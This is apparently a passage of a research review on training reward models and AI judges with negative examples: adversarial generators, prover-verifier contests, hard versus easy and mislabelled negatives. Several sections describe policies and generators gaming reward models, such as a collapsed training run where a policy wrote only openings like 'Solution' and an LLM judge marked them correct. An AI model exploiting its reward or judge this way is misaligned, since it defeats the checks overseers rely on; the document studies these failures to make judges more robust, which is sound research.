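Removing the check on the answer did the most damage. Without it, nothing made the generator write wrong answers, so many of the rejected answers were probably correct, and DPO trained the policy to avoid them.

### The reward model that the generator fooled

The reward model was built on Qwen3-4B and trained on pairs of right and wrong sampled answers. It ranked 98.89% of 14,181 test pairs correctly, but these pairs seem to come from the same problems as its training data. On pairs from MATH-500, a separate set of problems, its accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 72.7% for GPT-4.1 and 48.5% for Qwen3-4B without the extra training.

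In a published example, the same reward model gave these scores to three answers to one problem:

| Answer | Score | Chance that the correct answer beats it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | +3.21 | – |
| Ordinary sampled failure | −3.13 | 99.8% |
| Generator's wrong answer | +3.34 | 47% |

The last column applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the score differences. The example is fairly typical. Most of the generator's wrong answers had positive scores, and their score distribution was much closer to that of correct answers than ordinary failures' was. The scores of the generator's answers would have to move by an average of at least 1.12 points to match the distribution for correct answers, compared with 3.70 for ordinary failures.

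So a reward model can be nearly perfect on sampled failures and still be unable to reject wrong answers from a generator trained to score highly with it. Those answers may contain subtle errors that any judge would find hard to spot, or they may share some feature that this particular reward model overrates. Testing them on human readers, or on a reward model not used in the training, would help show which explanation is right.

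### What the negatives did for a policy

In their main experiment, Di and colleagues further trained three language models that had already had ordinary reinforcement learning on maths. The table gives averages over seven tests, recalculated from the individual scores because the published averages divide the sum of seven scores by eight.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
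| None | 40.3% | 33.1% | 22.5% |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 45.1% | 36.7% | 28.0% |
| RL, then fine-tuning on wrong reasoning | 43.3% | 36.4% | 26.8% |
| RL, then DPO with sampled failures | 44.4% | 32.3% | 27.4% |
| RL, then DPO with negatives from a generator trained by an AI judge | 44.2% | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| RL, then DPO with the generator's plausible negatives | 45.6% | 37.4% | 28.3% |

Plausible negatives were the only kind that improved on reinforcement learning (RL) for all three models, but by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. The abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03% over models trained with RL, which matches the published gap between plausible negatives and fine-tuning on wrong reasoning for Qwen2.5-7B.

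The gains were also uneven. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 11.0% to 14.7% on the 2024 AIME, a hard maths competition, and from 85.7% to 90.4% on the ARC science questions. It fell on three of the other five tests. The results have no error bars, so the small average gains could be partly luck. The comparison with sampled failures is stronger evidence, because sampled failures lowered every model's average, in one case by more than 4 points.

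All of these results are for policies. Di and colleagues didn't retrain a reward model on the generator's answers, so there is no direct evidence that doing so would make it score the +3.34 answer below the correct one. In their pairs, the policy wrote every chosen answer and the generator wrote every rejected one, so authorship predicts every label.

### Training the judge as well

Once a generator has found errors that a fixed reward model scores highly, further training does little to push it towards new ones. Several methods therefore train a judge and a generator against each other.

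In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues published prover-verifier games, an early version of this approach for language models. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a contest between a powerful prover, which writes solutions, and a weaker verifier, which scores them. The aim was to make solutions easier to follow, but according to *SPC*, this reduced performance.

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, used a contest to train the judge. Their generator rewrites one step of a correct solution to make it wrong, and a process reward model decides whether the step is right. Suppose the original step is "A 20% tax on 60 is 12". The rewards would be:

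| Rewritten step | Judge's verdict | Generator's reward | Judge's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "A 20% tax on 80 is 16" | Right | +1 | −1 |
| "A 20% tax on 80 is 16" | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| "20% of 60 is 12" | Right | −1 | +1 |
| "20% of 60 is 12" | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The generator gets its lowest reward, a negative one, when the step it writes is correct, and zero when the step contains an obvious error.

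A program decides whether the rewritten step is wrong by comparing it with the reference solution. The rewrite has to be between half and twice the length of the original. It also has to be similar to the original without being a copy, which prevents the generator from winning with nonsense. The program then tests whether the two steps are mathematically equivalent, and looks for faults such as dividing by zero or mixing up units.

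Both players started as copies of Llama-3.1-8B and took turns training, each for five updates while the other stayed fixed. One of Juneja and colleagues' examples, a problem about a die with the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, shows how the errors changed. If the first roll is odd, all odd faces double, and if it is even, all even faces halve. The task is to find the probability that the second roll is a 2.

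- After 500 training steps, the generator claimed that three of the faces were odd.
- After 1,000, it misread the rule and doubled every face.
- After 3,000, it worked out both cases correctly, with probabilities of 1/3 and 1/6, and then took their plain average to get 1/4.

The last answer is wrong because an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one. The correct weighted average is 2/9. The arithmetic in the step is correct, so a judge has to understand the method to find the mistake.

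Juneja and colleagues then used the process reward model to guide other language models, which could try each step up to five times. The table compares the models' average accuracy on five maths and science tests with their accuracy when guided by ReST-MCTS, the best existing process reward model in the comparison. ReST-MCTS gets its step labels from a search over many possible solutions.

| Model being guided | ReST-MCTS | Trained against a generator |
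| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3% | 83.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.9% | 81.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.0% | 52.9% |

The average gain, calculated from the paper's individual scores, is 2.3 points, although the paper reports 3.4. The largest improvement, about 5 points, was on olympiad problems. On MATH500, the test most like the training data, the new model was slightly worse on average.

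Each process reward model also supplied a reward for training Gemma-3-12B, alongside a reward for a correct final answer. Gemma's accuracy on MATH500 reached 86.8% with the new reward model, 83.0% with ReST-MCTS and 80.0% with the final-answer reward alone. This is better evidence that the new reward model is robust, because a model trained on its scores has many chances to exploit its mistakes.

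Chen and colleagues set up a similar contest but trained a critic, which explains in writing what is wrong with a step before giving its verdict. Their "sneaky generator" picks one of five types of error and rewrites a correct step to contain it. If the generator produces a real error and the critic misses it, the generator gets +1 and the critic gets −1. If the critic catches the error, the critic gets +1 and the generator gets −1.

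They confirmed each error with a strict form of Monte Carlo estimation, keeping a pair of steps only if at least 75% of continuations from the original step succeeded and none from the rewritten step did. This filter also discards some real errors, because the model sometimes recovers from them.

After two rounds of the contest, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench had risen from 70.8% to 77.7%. It was important that the two models were evenly matched. The generator was weaker than the critic from the start, and the gap grew after both had trained once, so Chen and colleagues paired the trained generator with the original critic for the second round. This gave them more errors that the critic had missed.

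Training both players may also reduce the risk that the judge learns to detect who wrote a step instead of whether it is correct. If the judge starts to recognise the generator's style or other traces of editing, the generator's reward falls until those traces are gone. A fixed reward model that ignores the traces doesn't reward the generator for removing them. But none of these studies tested whether the traces disappeared, and in both contests the generator still wrote the wrong steps while the correct ones came from elsewhere.

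### Searching without an answer key

These contests need a reference solution or a known final answer. A request for advice or a summary has neither, so a generator rewarded for fooling the judge could write a good answer. The judge would then learn to reject good answers.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, replaced the answer key with a second reward model. Their generator earns

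R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from the other one, and λ is between 8 and 12. R₁ also has to be higher than the average score of ordinary answers to the prompt. The generator is therefore looking for answers that one model likes and the other strongly dislikes.

This rule steers the generator away from plausible errors, because the generator can only succeed with faults that a reward model can detect. Suppose λ is 10 and an ordinary answer scores 0 with both models. If both overrate the 76 solution and give it a 1, its reward is 1 − 10 = −9. A strange answer that scores 1 with the model under attack and −2 with the other gets a reward of 1 + 20 = 21.

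The results fit this reasoning. The generator found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models of the time. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third overrated text without punctuation. Human judges rated the generator's answer as worse in 79% to 100% of the sampled pairs. These negatives are obvious errors to a person, but they were hard for the reward models that overrated them.

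Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as rejected responses. Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. The method tripled the computation, and it seems to protect a reward model from strange answers without making it much better at judging normal ones.

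Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, avoided training a generator against the reward model. Their method, REFORM, steers a language model while it writes. To produce a bad answer with a high score, it starts with a policy trained on reversed preferences, so that the policy favors harmful answers. At each point it considers only the policy's most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and picks the one with the highest value of

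r(x, answer so far plus the token) + α log π(token)

The first term raises the reward model's score and the second keeps the text fluent. REFORM also steers an ordinary policy toward good answers that the reward model scores low. For example, a refusal to explain how to make a bomb might lose points for writing "DANGEROUS" in capitals.

REFORM's search for good answers that the reward model underrated was more useful than its search for bad answers that the model overrated. Random changes, or prompting a language model with a list of attributes, found overrated bad answers about as well as REFORM did, but often failed to find underrated good ones. A reward model can therefore misjudge preferred answers as well as rejected ones.

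The method relies on reversed preferences to guarantee that an answer is bad. This is reasonable for harmlessness, the subject of both datasets in the study, because a policy trained to prefer harmful answers will usually write them. It is less convincing for correctness, because a policy trained on reversed maths preferences might still solve many problems correctly, or might learn to write badly instead of learning to give wrong answers.

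Pathmanathan and Huang made new versions of only 5% of the training pairs. Afterwards, the reward model was more robust on average to padding, repetition and misspelled words, though slightly less robust to capital letters. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, a later version of the work, reports an average improvement in robustness of 35% to 45% across two language models.

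A reversed policy and a second reward model are both weak substitutes for knowing the answer, and the second reward model may miss the same errors as the first. An AI judge can fail too. For one of the reward models that Bukharin and colleagues attacked, people judged the generator's answer worse in 83% of pairs, but Llama 405B, a large language model from 2024, judged it worse in only 24%. For open-ended prompts, developers will probably need people to check at least a sample of the negatives before training on them.

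### When the errors become too similar

A generator gets the same reward for repeating a successful trick as for finding a new one, so its errors tend to become less varied. Di and colleagues used a language model to classify the mistakes in their data. Ordinary failures mostly contained faulty reasoning, while their generator mainly produced false facts and misused theorems. Training a reward model only on the generator's answers would give it few examples of the faulty reasoning that the policy produces more often.

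Juneja and colleagues' judge had nearly the opposite weakness. It repeatedly accepted theorems used where they don't apply. In one case, it accepted a solution that applied a test for alternating series to a series whose terms don't alternate in sign. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator rarely produced this kind of error, so the judge rarely had to detect it.

Juneja and colleagues tried to keep the errors varied by adding a bonus for unpredictable output and a penalty for moving far from the original model. Removing the bonus lowered accuracy by about 4 points on each of three tests. They also proved that a generator trained with the penalty gives every possible output a probability above zero. This guarantee is weak because the probability can still be tiny. With their settings, the formula multiplies the odds of an error that always fools the judge, relative to one the judge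 always catches, by more than 10²¹.

The narrowing is most extreme when the same model writes and judges the answers and earns more reward when they are easy to judge. *V1* (2026) trains a single model to write solutions and to judge them in pairs. If both solutions in a pair can be wrong, the model may start to write empty answers, because it can earn a high reward for correctly judging them as wrong.

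Bukharin and colleagues got the best policy with around 1,000 adversarial pairs, and adding more of the generator's answers made it worse. They suggest that the pairs were too similar and the reward model overfitted to them. They also found little gain after two rounds of attack and retraining.

A judge can also stop catching old errors as it learns to catch new ones. If the generator stops making "net change" mistakes because the judge now catches them, those mistakes disappear from the training data, and the judge may start to accept them again. Juneja and colleagues therefore used wrong steps from both earlier and current versions of the generator for half of the data, and correct steps for the other half. A developer can also mix in wrong answers sampled from the policy.

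## How hard the wrong answers should be

Training a generator against a reward model makes its wrong answers more and more like right ones. It is unclear whether developers should want this, because few experiments have changed the difficulty of the wrong answers without changing much else.

### Three grades of wrong answer

Hamdan and Yuret came closest, with their wrong answers from the same science question, from other questions in the test and from an unrelated test. They built both of their adapters on Mistral-7B, a 2023 language model. The one trained on right answers is the positive head, and the one trained on wrong answers is the negative head. The combined model picks the option with the highest value of

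log P₊(answer | question) − log P₋(answer | question)

where P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that the two heads give the answer. An ideal reward model learns the same kind of log ratio. Here each half has its own model, so Hamdan and Yuret could replace the wrong answers and leave the right ones alone.

| Training | Accuracy on science questions |
| --- | --- |
| None | 60.0% |
| Right answers only | 66.3% |
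| Right answers, plus wrong answers from an unrelated test | About 70% |
| Right answers, plus wrong answers to the same questions | 81.2% |

Most of the gain came when the number of wrong answers rose from 64 to 128. That step took only eight training updates and added nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of right answers added less than 1. Such a small number of wrong answers can't have taught the model much science, so Hamdan and Yuret think the answers helped it use what it already knew.

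On new questions, the positive head made right answers more likely but hardly reduced the probability of the most tempting wrong ones. The negative head made those wrong answers much more likely and the right answers less likely, although it had never trained on a right answer. On the coat question, the positive head would make 72 more likely and leave the probability of 76 almost unchanged, while subtracting the negative head would make 76 less likely.

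On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a short text, accuracy rose from 84.7% with the positive head alone to 96.3% with both heads. This result is less convincing because a language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings and people wrote the right ones, so the negative head may have learned to recognise machine-written text. The science result is less open to this problem because wrong answers to other science questions helped less than wrong answers to the same question, despite having much the same style.

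### One-word changes

*CWM* trains a language model to score actions in a simulated science lab, where each valid action is compared with sixteen invalid ones. Some of the invalid actions change nothing, some are actions the simulator rejects, and some come from other tasks. The hardest errors appear only in the test, where the right and wrong actions differ by one word, as in "heat the water" and "cool the water".

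The table shows how often the model scored the valid action highest. One version of the model learned to judge each action separately, and the other learned to rank the valid action above all sixteen invalid ones at once.

| Wrong actions in the test | Cases | Untrained | Judged separately | Ranked together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refused by the simulator | 225 | 68.9% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
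| Taken from other tasks | 306 | 85.9% | 92.2% | 95.4% |
| One word changed | 74 | 48.6% | 86.5% | 93.2% |

Both versions were trained on the same wrong actions, so the last two columns compare two losses, and the gap in the bottom row comes from five cases. Comparing them with the untrained model is more useful. It did worse than random scoring (59.5%) on the one-word changes, and training on easier errors fixed most of that, so training errors don't have to be as subtle as the subtlest ones the model will have to detect. But no version was trained on easy errors alone, so we can't tell how much the harder ones contributed.

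*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* includes a version of that missing comparison. The 2026 paper trains an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers, so that texts expressing the same preference end up close together. Each training example has an original text, a positive that should end up near it and a negative that shouldn't. A hard negative shares most of its words with the original, and a hard positive shares few.

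| Positives | Negatives | Accuracy on natural examples | Accuracy on hard examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | Easy | 64.3% | 71.1% |
| Hard | Easy | 66.0% | 74.1% |
| Easy | Hard | 66.8% | 78.9% |
| Hard | Hard | 68.5% | 79.9% |

All four rows use the same 2,000 original texts. In the first row, a model can succeed by counting the words each answer shares with the original, because the average overlap is 0.91 for positives and 0.12 for negatives. In the second row, both overlaps are 0.12, so counting shared words no longer works. Hard negatives helped more than equalizing the overlap did, which suggests that they did more than remove this shortcut.

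When both the positives and the negatives are hard, though, the shortcut reverses. The negatives now share more words with the original than the positives do, so a model could learn to treat shared words as a sign of a negative. If the hard test examples have the same pattern, this would inflate the score on them, so the 4-point gain on natural examples is better evidence.

### Reward models trained on easy and hard pairs

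None of these studies trained a standard reward model, but Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) did in *Curriculum-RLAIF*. They made easy pairs by prompting a language model once for a good answer and once for a bad one. For hard pairs, they sampled two answers without such guidance and had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, choose between them. Medium pairs combined a guided answer with an unguided one.

They trained each reward model on the same number of pairs, then used it to train a policy starting from Gemma-2B. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each policy's answers to Gemma-2B's.

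| Pairs used for the reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 83% | 87% | 77% |
| Hard | 83% | 86% | 80% |
| Hard, sorted from easiest to hardest | 90% | 88% | 85% |
| Easy, then medium, then hard | 92% | 93% | 88% |

Training on easy pairs alone worked about as well as training on hard pairs alone. Sorting the hard pairs accounts for most of the improvement in harmlessness but little of the improvement in helpfulness, which came more from adding the other kinds of pair. The results support using a range of difficulty, at least for a small model. They provide little evidence about plausible errors, because two unguided answers may both be good.

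Sun and colleagues found a clearer disadvantage to close pairs. They sampled ten answers to each prompt and scored them with a public reward model, which they also used in place of human labellers. In one condition they paired the two middle-ranked answers, and in the other they paired the best with the worst. They then trained new reward models on the pairs and used each one to select the best of 500 answers.

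Reward models trained on pairs of middle-ranked answers often failed to improve the selected answers, while those trained on the best and worst answers did well. Randomly sampled answers differed in score about as little as the middle-ranked ones, so ordinary preference data may have the same problem.

Comparing answers across prompts largely solved this problem. A labeller might see the 72 solution to the coat question next to a mediocre summary of a news story and decide which answers its own prompt better. Each answer is judged against the prompt it was written for, unlike the borrowed answers in *RRM*. The gap in quality between the two answers is larger on average because prompts differ in how good their answers tend to be. Cross-prompt comparisons helped most when the answers to each prompt were similar, and did no obvious harm when they were varied.

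Part of this result follows from the experiment's design. Sun and colleagues' simulated labeller made more mistakes when two scores were close, which is realistic but puts close pairs at a disadvantage. In one of their worked cases, it labels only 67.5% of random pairs correctly. The same public reward model also judged the selected answers, so any shortcut it used would have counted as quality. The prompts came from conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, where few answers are simply wrong.

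### Close in looks or close in quality

Much of the disagreement comes from using "hard" in two senses. The 72 and 76 solutions are hard to tell apart because they look alike, though only one is correct. Sun and colleagues' middle-ranked answers are hard to tell apart because they are close in quality.

| | Look alike | Look different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One is clearly better | The 72 solution and the 76 solution | The 72 solution and the rant |
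| About equally good | The 72 solution and a copy with "gives" for "leaves" | The 72 solution and "60 after discount, 72 with tax" |

A plausible negative should contain a real error that is hard to spot. If the two answers are equally good, the pair has no meaningful label except a tie. A developer can't separate these two kinds of pair by reward margin, because the margin can be small either when the answers are equally good or when the reward model has missed an error. The developer can only tell which by checking the answers themselves.

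### Mislabelled negatives

Search engine developers met this problem before reward model developers did. Training a model to rank passages of text requires relevant and irrelevant passages for each query. Annotators usually mark one or a few relevant passages, and the training data treats the rest as irrelevant. A passage picked at random is nearly always irrelevant. *CWM* notes that ranking improves with hard negatives, which are unmarked passages that an existing search system ranks highly. But annotators never read most of the collection, so they can miss relevant passages, and hard negatives are the unmarked passages most likely to answer the query. Some later methods used a second model to remove these false negatives before training.

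Rejected answers carry the same risk. Suppose a developer has 10,000 rejected answers, 200 of which are actually correct. A reward model gives the wrong answers an average score of 0 and the correct ones an average of 2, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. To get hard negatives, the developer keeps only the rejected answers that score above a cutoff.

| Cutoff | Wrong answers kept | Correct answers kept | Share mislabelled |
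| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9,800 | 200 | 2% |
| 0 | 4,900 | 195 | 4% |
| 1 | 1,555 | 168 | 10% |
| 2 | 223 | 100 | 31% |
| 3 | 13 | 32 | 71% |

The selection discards wrong answers much faster than correct ones mislabelled as wrong, so the mislabelled share grows even though the selection adds no new labelling mistakes. A better reward model increases that share further. If it gives the correct answers an average score of 3, the mislabelled share above a cutoff of 2 rises from 31% to 43%.

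When both answers in a pair are correct, a reward model can't learn anything about correctness from the pair, so it learns whatever else separates them. For example, an answer checker that looks for "72" might reject every solution that ends in "seventy-two", and the reward model would learn to prefer digits. Labellers and AI judges can also reverse a pair by marking the wrong answer as better. In the two-weight model, frequent reversals of the plausible pairs left polish with too much influence.

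Lin and colleagues tested how labelling accuracy depends on difficulty, using summaries whose human labels came with a confidence rating from 1 to 9. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with the human labels less often when the people were less confident. Labelling errors will therefore be a bigger problem for some tasks than others. A program can confirm that an answer of 76 is wrong however convincing the solution looks, but there is no such check for which of two good summaries is worse.

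One remedy is to let labellers decline to choose. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), simulated people taught robots by comparing pairs of movements. They gave fewer wrong answers when they could answer "about equal". Using the "about equal" answers as data, instead of discarding them, improved learning further in three of the four tasks.

### Difficult pairs in DPO

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, make the strongest case against training on difficult pairs. They trained models with DPO on half of a preference dataset, measured the loss on each pair in the other half, and repeated this with different splits. They counted pairs with a high loss as difficult. A policy trained on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback did much better than one trained on the whole dataset.

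| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | All pairs | Easiest half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 12.5% | 28.9% |
| Mistral-7B, corrected for length | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, corrected for length | 18.2% | 24.9% |

Presenting the easy pairs in order of difficulty worked about as well as shuffling them, so the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs. Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. On another dataset, the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. Gao and colleagues conclude that the difficult pairs are too hard for the smaller models to learn.

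They also argue that wrong labels aren't the main cause, because reversing the labels on the most difficult 40% of pairs didn't help. This test is weak, because if 30% of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would make 70% wrong. A better test reversed only the labels that a separate reward model disagreed with, and this raised win rates by less than a point. However, that reward model may have missed many of the errors. Difficult examples also caused a larger drop on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs, than on the cleaner dataset.

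Filtering by loss has another drawback when a shortcut runs through the data. The two-weight model trained on cartoonish pairs gives these losses:

| Pair | Margin | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 72 solution over the rant | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| 72 solution over the 76 solution | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Scrappy right answer over the 76 solution | −0.4 | 0.91 |

The filter would remove the last pair first, although it is the only one of the three in which the wrong answer is more polished. Something similar may have happened with length. Gao and colleagues report that their method tends to favor longer responses, and they attribute this to a possible bias in the data. If longer answers usually win, the pairs that a shorter answer wins will often look difficult.

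They caution that they validated their claim only for DPO. When two answers are very similar, DPO training can lower the probability of both, so the policy becomes less likely to write even the good answer. A reward model doesn't write answers, so it can't have this problem. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) describes the drop in both probabilities as a particular risk with hard-to-distinguish pairs. It divided UltraFeedback by the gap between the two answers' ratings and found that pairs with small gaps led to slower training and worse policies. It argues for training differently on such pairs rather than discarding them all.

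Other DPO results favor harder negatives. In *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025), a policy trained on school maths problems did better the harder its negatives were. Di and colleagues also got better results from plausible negatives than from ordinary sampled failures. Both studies used problems with known right answers. UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model's ratings, so its close pairs are more likely to be mislabelled or equally good. This would explain why harder pairs helped in maths and hurt in UltraFeedback, though the datasets differ in other ways. The delta learning results fit this explanation too, since the policies improved as the gap between the two source models grew, up to a point.

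Making negatives harder can also make them less varied. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* also made negatives harder by lowering the sampling temperature, which keeps a model closer to its most likely answers. A moderate reduction helped, but at very low temperatures the answers became too similar and the policy got worse.

### Answers with nothing in them

A training set of convincing errors can leave out the crudest failures, which matter once a policy is optimized for high scores. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered such a failure when a training run collapsed. Their policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, a language model that compared each response with the correct answer, kept marking these as correct.

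They then tested ten empty responses on many judges, using five sets of reasoning questions. The responses included a blank space, a colon and "Let's solve this problem step by step." The table gives the share that each judge accepted as correct.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
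| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 160,000 ordinary judgements | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus 20,000 opening sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures don't describe current judges, but they do show that judges can accept obviously wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people more often than the 7B model did on ordinary responses, yet it accepted far more empty ones. When Zhao and colleagues left the question out of the prompt, the 72B model's average rate of accepting empty responses on school maths fell from 87.6% to zero. It may have been checking whether the reference answer solved the question and ignoring the response.

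To repair the fault, they had GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 of the training questions, kept only the first sentence of each answer and labelled it wrong. For the coat question, that sentence might be "To find the final price, we need to apply the discount and then the tax." The trained judge rejected nearly all of the ten test responses, including the blank space, although none of them appeared among these negatives. Its accuracy on ordinary answers barely changed, going from 95.0% to 94.5% on one benchmark and from 82.5% to 84.4% on a harder one.

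The last two rows of the table show the effect of adding the opening sentences as negatives. Ordinary training had already removed most of the problem, and the extra negatives dealt with the rest. The rest still mattered, because a policy in reinforcement learning can exploit the reward model with a single response that reliably earns a reward.

Zhao and colleagues trained judges that answer yes or no, but a reward model trained on pairs can have the same gap. If every rejected answer is a well-written solution with one mistake, the training data doesn't determine how the model will score an answer that is only a blank space.

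### Covering the range

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give a mathematical reason to combine different kinds of pair. They studied which pairs a developer should pay people to label. For the last layer of a reward model, the information in a pair is

p(1 − p) × δδᵀ

where p is the predicted probability that the first answer wins and δ is the difference between the two answers' representations. The first factor is largest when the outcome is uncertain. It is 0.25 at a margin of zero and 0.10 at a margin of 2. The second factor is a matrix that records which features differ and by how much. They compare an overly easy pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

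They choose the pairs whose matrices, added together, have the largest determinant. In their tests of eight selection rules, this kind of rule gave strong and stable results. The other rules included taking the pairs closest to 50% and taking those with the largest predicted gap.

In the two-weight example, the cartoonish pairs have the differences (1, 3) and the plausible pairs have (1, 0). If a is the total of p(1 − p) over the cartoonish pairs and b is the total over the plausible ones, the determinant is 9ab, which is zero if either kind is missing. With cartoonish pairs alone, training can't separate correctness from polish. The two answers in a plausible pair don't differ in polish, so training only on those pairs leaves any weight that pretraining put on polish unchanged.

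This doesn't make the rant a good negative. The formula assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and it describes how precisely the data could determine the weights, not what a network learns in one pass. Polish has to vary, but it can vary in pairs where it doesn't favor the right answer. A developer can do this at every level of difficulty by choosing the right answer to match the wrong one:

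| Rejected answer | Chosen answer | What no longer gives the label away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Let's solve this step by step." | "The final price is 72." | Length |
| The rant | "25% OFF MAKES IT 60!!! Add tax and it's 72!!!" | Tone |
| The garble | "60 after discount, 72 with tax" | Neatness |
| The 76 solution | The 72 solution | Length, tone and neatness |

The first row applies to the opening sentences that Zhao and colleagues added. All 20,000 are short and labeled "wrong", so a judge could learn to reject short responses. Their benchmark results suggest that this did little harm, but it might harm a reward model more if most of its other data also favored long answers. Including short right answers protects against this.

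Obvious failures like these can be a small share of the data. The opening sentences made up only 11% of Zhao and colleagues' training set, and Bukharin and colleagues' adversarial answers also worked best in small numbers.

Developers have to check that features such as length are balanced at each level of difficulty, as well as across the whole dataset. Suppose half the pairs contain an obviously wrong answer and half a plausible one, and the rejected answer is the shorter one in 90% of the obvious pairs but only 10% of the plausible ones. The shorter answer is then rejected in exactly half of all pairs, so a check of length across the whole dataset would miss the problem. But a reward model that can recognise an obvious failure could score the longer answer higher in those pairs and the shorter answer higher in the rest, and get 90% of the labels right without judging whether any answer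 is correct.
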